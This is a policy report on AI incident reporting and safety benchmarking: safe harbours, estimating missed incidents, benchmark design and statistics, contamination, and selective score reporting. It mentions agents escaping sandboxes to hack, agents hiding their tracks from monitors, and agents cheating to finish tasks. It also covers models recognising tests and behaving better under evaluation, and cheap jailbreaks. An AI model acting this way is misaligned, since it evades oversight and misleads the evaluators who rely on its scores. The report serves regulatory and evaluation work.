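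The main argument against a safe harbour is that it weakens deterrence. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in claims. Hiding it would cost $30 million if outsiders found out, but the chance of that is only 20%, so the expected cost is $6 million. A company that cared only about money would hide the incident.

A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $4 million would persuade the company to report. But an incident would then cost it $4 million instead of an expected $6 million, so its financial incentive to prevent one would fall by a third. If outsiders instead had a 40% chance of finding out, hiding an incident would cost $12 million on average, so the company would report it at a cost of $10 million. Better outside detection therefore increases both reporting and deterrence, whereas a safe harbour increases reporting but weakens deterrence. A safe harbour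 may still be worthwhile if the reports prevent incidents at other companies.

The deterrence lost to a safe harbour depends on how much liability companies face now. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack someone. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, and it is hard to say who intended anything when an AI system acted by itself. If they are right, a safe harbour would waive little criminal liability and would matter mainly for regulatory action and civil claims.

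The Trump administration may already be moving this way. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The article is a weak source, from a software company's news page, and gives conflicting dates for the meeting, so the details may be wrong. Such a policy would reverse the threatening tone of October, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

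GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which is sensible because little is known about their effect on AI companies. Experience in aviation suggests that a safe harbour should cover only inadvertent failures that a company reports within days, and exclude deliberate wrongdoing and serious harm. The company should be protected only if it keeps the evidence and fixes the fault. Victims should be able to claim compensation using other evidence, even if they cannot use the report itself.

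*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports safe harbours but also describes an incentive that does not waive any liability. Developers would pay a deposit and gradually get it back as long as they took part in the reporting scheme in good faith. Someone would have to judge good faith, which is difficult when the worst offence is failing to report an incident at all.

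### What a rise in reports means

Safe harbours, better monitoring and protection for staff should increase the number of reports, which can make the industry look more dangerous as it becomes safer. Suppose AI companies have 300 reportable events in a year. They notice 40% of them (120) and report half of those, so the regulator receives 60 reports. The next year there are only 200 events, but the companies notice 80% of them (160) and report 90% of those, so the regulator receives 144 reports.

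Reports have risen by 140% while events have fallen by a third, because the regulator now hears about 72% of events (0.8 × 0.9), up from 20% (0.4 × 0.5). If the two years came in the opposite order, reports would fall from 144 to 60, and a minister could announce a success even though there were 50% more events and the regulator missed most of them.

A regulator can't tell these cases apart by counting reports, so it has to estimate the two percentages separately. An inspector can estimate the share of noticed events that a company reports by comparing the company's internal list of incidents with the reports it filed. In the first year, the inspector would find 120 events on the companies' lists and 60 reports.

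Estimating what share of events the companies notice is harder, because nobody has a list of the events everyone missed. One method is to plant harmless fake incidents and count how many the monitors catch. Another, adapted from how ecologists estimate animal populations, is to have an outside team search a random selection of logs without knowing what the companies have found. Suppose the team finds 50 events in the first year, and the companies had already noticed 20 of them. That suggests the companies notice about 40% of events (20 / 50), and since they noticed 120, the total is about 300 (120 / 0.4).

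This works only if the two searches are independent. An agent that hides its tracks well may escape both, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate. The outside team also needs a complete set of logs to choose from, and Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models at first missed a whole set of transcripts.

Without such checks, a regulator can still learn something about a developer's monitoring from who found each incident first. If victims, journalists and outside researchers keep finding incidents that the developer missed, its monitoring is probably poor, even if it files few reports.

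## Building a benchmark that every company can be held to

Audits and incident reports mostly cover one company at a time. If two developers call the risk from their models low, a reader can't tell whether they mean the same thing, because each chose its own tests. A shared benchmark replaces these with one set of tests for every developer.

Safety testing has long lacked a benchmark that every company can be held to. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University noted in *HELM Safety* (2024) that developers reported fairly standard results for their models' abilities, but that nothing ensured major models were given the same safety tests. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. The supply of tests has grown since. The security company Gray Swan, which produces the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*,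 alone runs 17 benchmarks and has published 78 model reports. But no American or European law requires a frontier developer to reach a set score on any of these tests.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Safety benchmarks measure quite different things, and a good result on one can coexist with a terrible result on another.

A capability test should show what a model can do at its best, preferably with its filters off. A high score on hacking tasks means the model needs strong safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model has them.

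A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the finished product. The research group FAR.AI measures this as the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into assisting with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. It tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two resisted the jailbreak attempts, and the other two were jailbroken for under $300 each.

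A behaviour test, also called a propensity evaluation, measures what a model tends to do when nobody is attacking it. Gray Swan gives agents 25 ordinary scenarios and counts how often they cheat to finish the job.

A regulator could use a capability result to decide whether a duty applies and a safeguard result to decide whether the company has met it. The regulator would have learned little from either about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since no user had asked them to leave their sandbox.

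Safeguard scores also need to reflect whether a chatbot answers harmless requests, because one that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

### From a harm to a threshold

In July 2026 the international network of government AI institutes published its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers choosing and running existing capability tests, but most of its advice also applies to building new ones. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model would let an amateur break into a hospital's computers.

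The regulator first has to define the harm precisely enough to test, for example "an amateur with a laptop and a week to spare copies patient records from a hospital network" rather than "cyber risk". The definition should also state what it excludes, such as attacks by experienced criminals.

The regulator next needs tasks that represent the harm. It might build 60 practice networks that resemble those of real hospitals. A multiple-choice quiz about hacking would be cheaper, but it would have poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. NAAIMES warns that automatic scoring leads designers to favour whatever a machine can easily score. If nobody is defending the practice networks, they will be easier to attack than a real hospital's, and the regulator should say so in the results.

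A score of 10% means little without a baseline. To set one, professional security testers and amateurs could try to break into the same networks without AI. If the professionals get into 60% of them and the amateurs into 2%, then amateurs who get into 10% with the model have improved by a worrying amount but are still far less skilled than professionals.

An earlier model can serve as a cheaper baseline. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model. The difference was only four challenges, which is weak evidence of progress.

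The most direct comparison is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others use only a basic tool such as an internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, and their methods are still unsettled. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft practices.

The regulator then has to set the test conditions. It should score every model the same way, but using the same prompts for every model can be unfair, because a model that does badly with one prompt might do better with another. A fairer rule would be to give every model the same tools, the same amount of computing and the same number of days with engineers trying to bring out its abilities. The regulator's engineers should do this work, since a company gains from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

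Engineers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score will get a misleading result. NAAIMES suggests exploring with two to five tasks and, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 60 hospital networks, that could mean 3 for exploring, 42 for tuning and 15 for the score. Fifteen is very few, so this regulator would need to build more networks or tune on a smaller share.

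The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed cares about the chance of succeeding at least once, so a benchmark for that threat should report it.

Part of the test has to stay secret, because published questions may be in a model's training data. Publishing a sample lets outsiders judge whether the tasks are sensible.

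Last, the regulator sets the level that triggers a duty. For the hospital test, this could be when amateurs using the model succeed half as often as professionals, which is 30% of the time in this example. The regulator should choose the level before seeing any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to set it just above the newest models' scores.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

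(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that passes 100 trials without a failure may still give dangerous help up to about 3% of the time. With 300 clean trials, this limit falls to about 1%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials.

A 1% rate is high for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If people make 2 million dangerous requests of the tested kind in a year, up to 20,000 could succeed. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a success, which is feasible with automated attacks but not with human experts.

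Attackers can also try repeatedly. Gray Swan estimated a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the lower rates on its tracker's front page in November. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of breaking the safeguards at least once. A company can reduce that chance by banning accounts after repeated attempts, so a test of the whole system should include those bans.

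The 1% limit also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers use 30 prompts and run each ten times, they have 300 results, but a model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it every time. In the worst case they have only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

A pass rule should also allow for bad luck. Suppose a standard allows a failure rate of up to 1%, and a model's true rate is a tenth of that, 0.1%. A rule of "no failures in 300 trials" would still reject the model 26% of the time. A rule of "at most one failure in 473 trials" supports the same claim that the failure rate is under 1%, but would reject this model only 8% of the time. It requires 173 more trials, which are probably worth the money when the decision could delay a product launch.

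*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to test models. It applies a statistical method from educational testing to the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, at 1–3% of the usual cost. A regulator could use a short test like this to check whether a company had quietly changed its model. But ten questions cannot show that a failure is rare, so they cannot replace the 300 trials.

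### AILuminate

The most developed attempt at a shared safety benchmark is AILuminate, from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that began by measuring the speed of AI hardware and software. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice.

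MLCommons hired three suppliers to write 24,000 prompts. Half form a practice set for developers, a tenth of which is public, and the other half form the secret official test. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a user who simply asks for something harmful, and others a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Several AI models together judge whether each response breaks the rules, and people check a small share of their decisions. MLCommons keeps the identity of these models secret so that a developer can't use them as a filter and get a perfect score.

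Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons sets the reference score at the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column of this table shows what the grades would mean if 2% of the reference system's responses broke the rules.

| Grade | Rate of violating responses | If the reference rate is 2% |
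|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

The standard therefore rises as small open models improve. If the reference rate fell to 1%, a system that broke the rules 2.5% of the time would drop from Good to Fair without changing. But a relative grade can't show that a system is safe enough, and MLCommons doesn't claim it can. Excellent is the only absolute grade, and the test is too small to confirm it for an individual hazard. Even a system with no violations in 1,000 prompts could have a true violation rate of 0.3%.

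The first published results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems from 2024. None was rated Excellent, four were Very Good, eight were Good, two were Fair and one was Poor. Mistral Large was rated Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output, so a company can raise its grade by adding a safeguard.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The test uses single prompts, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation. The judges make enough mistakes that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade. An expert attacker would also be much more effective than the test's prompts. In a related study, an automated tool raised the success rate of an attack from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

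MLCommons has since built a separate jailbreak test. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of the 39 systems tested received a lower grade under attack, with an average drop of 19.81 percentage points. None scored better than Good. But MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so a buyer could not use the results, and it warned that the judges' error rates made this version unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. It planned a full release for early 2026, but in June it still listed the test as a draft.

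In February MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, meant to turn scores into a simple risk label. Developers would get practice tests for tuning their models and an official test for the label. The benchmark's rules forbid training a system just to refuse the tested topics, and the heaviest penalty is a permanent ban. Practice tests still make it easier to improve a score without making a system much safer.

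AILuminate is a useful test of whether a chatbot helps ordinary people do harmful things. It was not designed to test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or evade its developer, the risks that most concern frontier regulators.

### Government tests and technical standards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre CAISI, now called CAISSI, test frontier models for their governments. AISI also publishes Inspect, free software that gives evaluators a standard way to run tests and record results. In October, the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

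The two centres belong to an international network with members from nine countries and the European Union. The network ran its first joint test in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered safeguards in ten languages and the behaviour of AI agents. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members agree on, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. Members had not settled how to test whole systems or how much to publish.

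The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). So far the network has agreed on how to test well, but it has no common test that every frontier model must take. Its July guide does not cover how to interpret results.

The US government is taking several approaches to AI benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on voluntary practices until the end of March. In July NIST launched a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, which is what a shared safety benchmark needs. But its first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026), and participation is voluntary (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches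 AI Model Evaluation Program*). By contrast, a NIST draft from August helps each organisation build its own tests instead of relying on what ANSI (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests".

On 3 August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret. A government has good reason to hide test questions, but if it also hides the metrics, outsiders cannot know what passing the tests means.

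Formal technical standards mostly cover procedure. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, lists the processes an organisation should have, but MLCommons points out that it does not specify measurements that would show that a model's risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible but does not name a test. European standards bodies are writing standards to support the AI Act, but mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, and the work is behind schedule.

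China has gone further than the others in setting numerical pass marks. Under its 2024 technical standard for generative AI services, TC260-003, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. But each company compiles its own question bank, so the fixed pass marks achieve little. Many of the forbidden topics are also political.

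### Who should own the test

AI companies have the most expertise and the best access to models, but they also gain the most from an easy test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest asking first who can build a given test, and only then who should. Their criteria include expertise, access to classified information, urgency, cost and how strongly the builder wants to prevent the harm being tested for.

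An industry body can spread the cost of a benchmark and get competitors to agree on it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale the Frontier Model Forum has proposed for rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. A common scale would help companies warn one another, but the forum's members would be defining how serious their own failures are. MLCommons has a broader membership, and its working group includes universities and civil society groups as well as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That makes a blatantly easy test less likely, but the companies being graded still help to design the test.

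Academics are more independent and publish their methods, which lets others find mistakes. But they rarely have early access to unreleased models or the money to maintain a secret test for years.

A state institute can protect secrets, use classified information and, if the law allows, compel companies to take part. It is also expensive, and governments have interests of their own. In 2025 the US centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were less secure than American ones. That may well be right, but the Chinese government is unlikely to accept a US government test as neutral.

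*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies run the measures but a public office define them, since the priorities of an industry consortium do not always match the public interest. This would be cheap, but for dangerous capabilities it would return control of elicitation to the company.

A better split would be for a public body to own the definition of harm, the threshold and the secret questions, and to pay academics and contractors to write the tasks. Companies could comment on the method without seeing the questions. The contractors would need the same checks on independence as auditors. In 2025, for instance, Meta bought 49% of Scale, the company that wrote DualChem.

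### Keeping the threshold up to date

The main objection to a fixed threshold is that AI changes faster than rules do. Once every leading model scores near the top, a test can no longer distinguish between them. A poor measure can also stay in use for years because companies have built their products around it.

Carmakers learned to do well on Europe's laboratory emissions test without cutting emissions as much on the road. Until 2017, European regulators measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a gentle driving cycle designed decades earlier. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and about 42% in 2015.

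Crash testing shows that regularly revising a benchmark can work. Euro NCAP, a body backed by governments, motoring clubs and insurers, gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. The car had changed little, but the tests had become much stricter. But Euro NCAP doesn't decide which cars may go on sale. If a similar body could stop a company from releasing an AI model, it would face far more pressure to leave the threshold alone or lower it.

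The body should revise the test on fixed dates, perhaps once a year, and sooner if leading models approach the maximum score. It should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so that readers can tell whether scores rose because models became safer or because the test became easier. It should also publish its reasons for any change to the threshold. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises comments in which some people suggested a standards board for AI, partly to avoid paying to develop the same standards several times.

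The questions will need to change much more often than the definition of the harm. In the hospital example, the regulator might replace a third of its practice networks every year because real hospitals update their software and old tasks leak. It could still keep the trigger at half the professionals' success rate, as long as professionals attempted the new networks too.

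## Checking whether a benchmark score can be trusted

Even a carefully built benchmark can produce a misleading score. The error can benefit the developer if the score is too high on a test of safe behaviour or too low on a test of hacking ability. Anyone who relies on a score needs to know how it could be wrong and how to check.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that almost all had at least one weakness in construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and kept those that introduced a new benchmark. Then 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its makers concluded.

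About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Tests of alignment often had this problem, because they measure loosely defined qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from whatever data was easiest to get, and another 27% took some of them that way. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from a maths exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam's writers choose convenient numbers, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from luck.

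These figures are somewhat uncertain because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample also ends in 2024 and covers academic papers, not the tests that companies and governments keep private.

The gap between a test and the real task can be large. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems that counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 fixes by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had accepted. Some of the rejected AI fixes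 were only untidy, but others broke different code or did not solve the problem. The agents, all from 2024 and 2025, could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of producing acceptable fixes.

The same method would also work for other benchmarks. Experts judge a random sample of the model's successes by the standard that applies in real life, with human work mixed in and without being told which is which. If the benchmark consists of break-ins to practice hospital networks, security professionals could judge how many of the model's successful attacks would have worked on an actively defended network. They should also look at some failures, because a test can understate a model's abilities too.

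### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified also suffered from faulty grading and from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Many of the problems were vague or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

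By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name missing from the description, so correct fixes failed. In 18.8% the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

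OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 broken problems alone are about 16% of the 500. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and a score of 90% would have been a warning sign. The leading model was within three points of 84%.

There were already signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later release of the software that had added that setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, and Google's could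 do so from a problem's identification number alone.

Unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two do not cancel out, because each affects some models more than others. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. This could look self-interested, because Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, as METR notes. But OpenAI's evidence included its own models, and others have lost confidence too. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it publishes its own results, having earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

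OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. This time, some of the tests were too lenient, so incomplete fixes could pass. A regulator that had adopted SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's advice would have had to replace it within months.

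Auditing only the failures would have missed those lenient tests, so a grading check should also cover answers that passed. Testers can check for contamination by asking a model for details that appear only in the hidden answers, or by writing new questions of similar difficulty after the model has finished training. If a model solves 80% of the old questions and 55% of the new ones, contamination probably explains much of the gap.

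### Publishing only the best result

Even a fair test can mislead if a company takes it many times and chooses which score to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that its organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

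Singh and colleagues tested how much luck alone could affect a score by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a company allowed to choose would publish the higher score. Two slightly different versions of a second model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

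Companies that test more versions also collect more of the questions Arena users ask, and can train on them. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, which competed in the Arena, and the organisers disputed parts of the paper, but the result with identical copies is hard to dismiss.

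A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score will, on average, overstate that version's ability. Suppose it has ten versions of equal ability, and the test has a standard error of 3 points, meaning that chance typically shifts a score by about that much. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, above the true value. With 27 versions, the excess would be about 6 points.

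A company that wants to show that its model is harmless can instead publish the lowest score from several runs, without falsifying anything. In the hospital example, a success rate of 30% triggered a duty. Suppose a model's true rate is 32%, again with a standard error of 3 points. A single run would score below 30% about a quarter of the time. In ten independent runs, at least one would score below 30% about 95% of the time, and the lowest score would average 27.4%.

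If the company had to publish all ten runs, readers could average them. The average would have a standard error of just under 1 point (3/√10) and would fall below 30% only about 2% of the time. So the extra runs make the result more accurate as long as the company publishes all of them.

Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Publication matters more, because the best of three equally good versions would still score about 2.5 points too high in the example.

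### How hard the testers tried

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model cannot do the tasks, or that the testers stopped the test too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this problem for the UK AI Security Institute by giving six models a much larger allowance of tokens than testers normally use, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer.

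| Benchmark | Usual allowance (tokens) | Allowance tested | Average gain from the larger allowance | Average gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
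| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The last column compares a model's first answer with the best of all its answers. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they cannot be added together. The gains also varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined tester could probably get higher scores from the same models.

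On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the institute did not find their maximum performance. Newer models also generally scored higher with large token limits, so a test with a small fixed limit may understate progress more with each generation.

Better tools can have a similar effect. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, computing environment and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and reported that key models performed significantly better when it reran them.

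Feedback also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. A hacker usually gets such feedback, because a break-in either works or fails, but someone following bad medical advice may not find out for months. So the test should give the model about as much feedback as it would get in the situation that worries the regulator.

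A company's low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is hard to interpret. If a developer reports that its model completed 15% of a set of hacking tasks without saying what tools, how many tokens or how many attempts it allowed, readers cannot tell how easily the model could have scored higher. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that such a claim describes only the configuration tested. The company also has less reason to seek a high score on this test than on the ones it advertises.

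A regulator could therefore require danger tests to use at least the tools, tokens and attempts that the company used to get its advertised scores. It could also ask for results at several allowances, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If a model scores 15%, 22% and 29% with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, its score is still rising and it could probably score above 29% with more. If it scores 15%, 16% and 16%, more tokens probably won't help, though better tools might. A reasonable place to stop testing is at what a well-funded attacker could afford.

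### When the model recognises a test

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the cars were clean in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, after regulators had spent more than a year pressing it for an explanation.

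Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may come to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. All 12 did much better than chance, and within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

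A model that can tell it is being tested when asked will not necessarily consider this unprompted, or behave differently if it does. There is some evidence that models do consider it unprompted and change their behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs that a model recognised a test on about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified problems, and in almost none of its real conversations. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Bharadwaj summarises a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. The study found that newer open models mention being tested more often in their reasoning, and that this inflates their safety scores. Other experiments have found that behaviour hardly changes when a model's reasoning mentions a test. The effect probably differs between models, and nobody yet knows how large it is in the most capable ones.

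Uncertainty about whether a model behaves differently when tested can be enough to make a test useless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. This was probably right, since a favourable report would have reassured people without good evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists test recognition among the things that reduce trust in some assessments.

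This problem affects some results more than others. A model that breaks into a practice network has that ability whether or not it recognised the test, but one that fails might have held back. Conclusions about behaviour are affected most, because a model that behaves well during a test may not do so in ordinary use. Bad behaviour is ambiguous too. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has recognised that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences.

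The best check is to measure behaviour in ordinary use, as the tests that caught Volkswagen did. Evaluators can compare a model's conduct in tests with logs of similar real tasks, as far as users' privacy allows. They can also report how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested, and score those runs separately. But a low count would not be very reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and a company could train it to stop mentioning tests without changing how it behaves in them.

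### Safety scores that rise with general ability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. For example, a truthfulness test that asks about popular myths favours models that know more. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no extra work on safety, and announce a higher safety score. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting better capabilities as progress on safety.

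Users of the larger model may still benefit from more truthful answers. But a regulator could learn little from the score about the company's safety work, and nothing about dangers that grow with ability, such as skill at hacking.

To check for this, a regulator can plot the safety scores of many models against their general ability and see whether a new model scores above the trend. If models of similar ability usually score 79% and the new one scores 80%, the company's safety work accounts for about one point at most.

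A later paper by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, traced most of the differences between models' safety scores to three separate factors, so some safety scores may follow general ability less closely than others. If newer models are also better at recognising tests, and some behave better when they do, their safety scores could rise with each generation even if their conduct in ordinary use stayed the same. A plot of safety scores against general ability would show the two rising together, but not whether knowledge or test recognition was the reason.

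### What a regulator can demand

Hidden tests are the main protection against contamination, but a company could save the questions once its servers process them. The test's owner should therefore run the test in a closed environment that the company cannot monitor, or replace the questions after each use.

Outsiders should rerun the company's tests, first with exactly the same settings and then with more effort to get the model's best performance. The exact rerun can reveal mistakes and lucky scores, and the second can reveal whether the company's tests understated what the model can do. Small differences between the company's score and the exact rerun mean little. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, luck alone will produce a gap of more than about 8 points only 5% of the time, so a larger gap needs an explanation.

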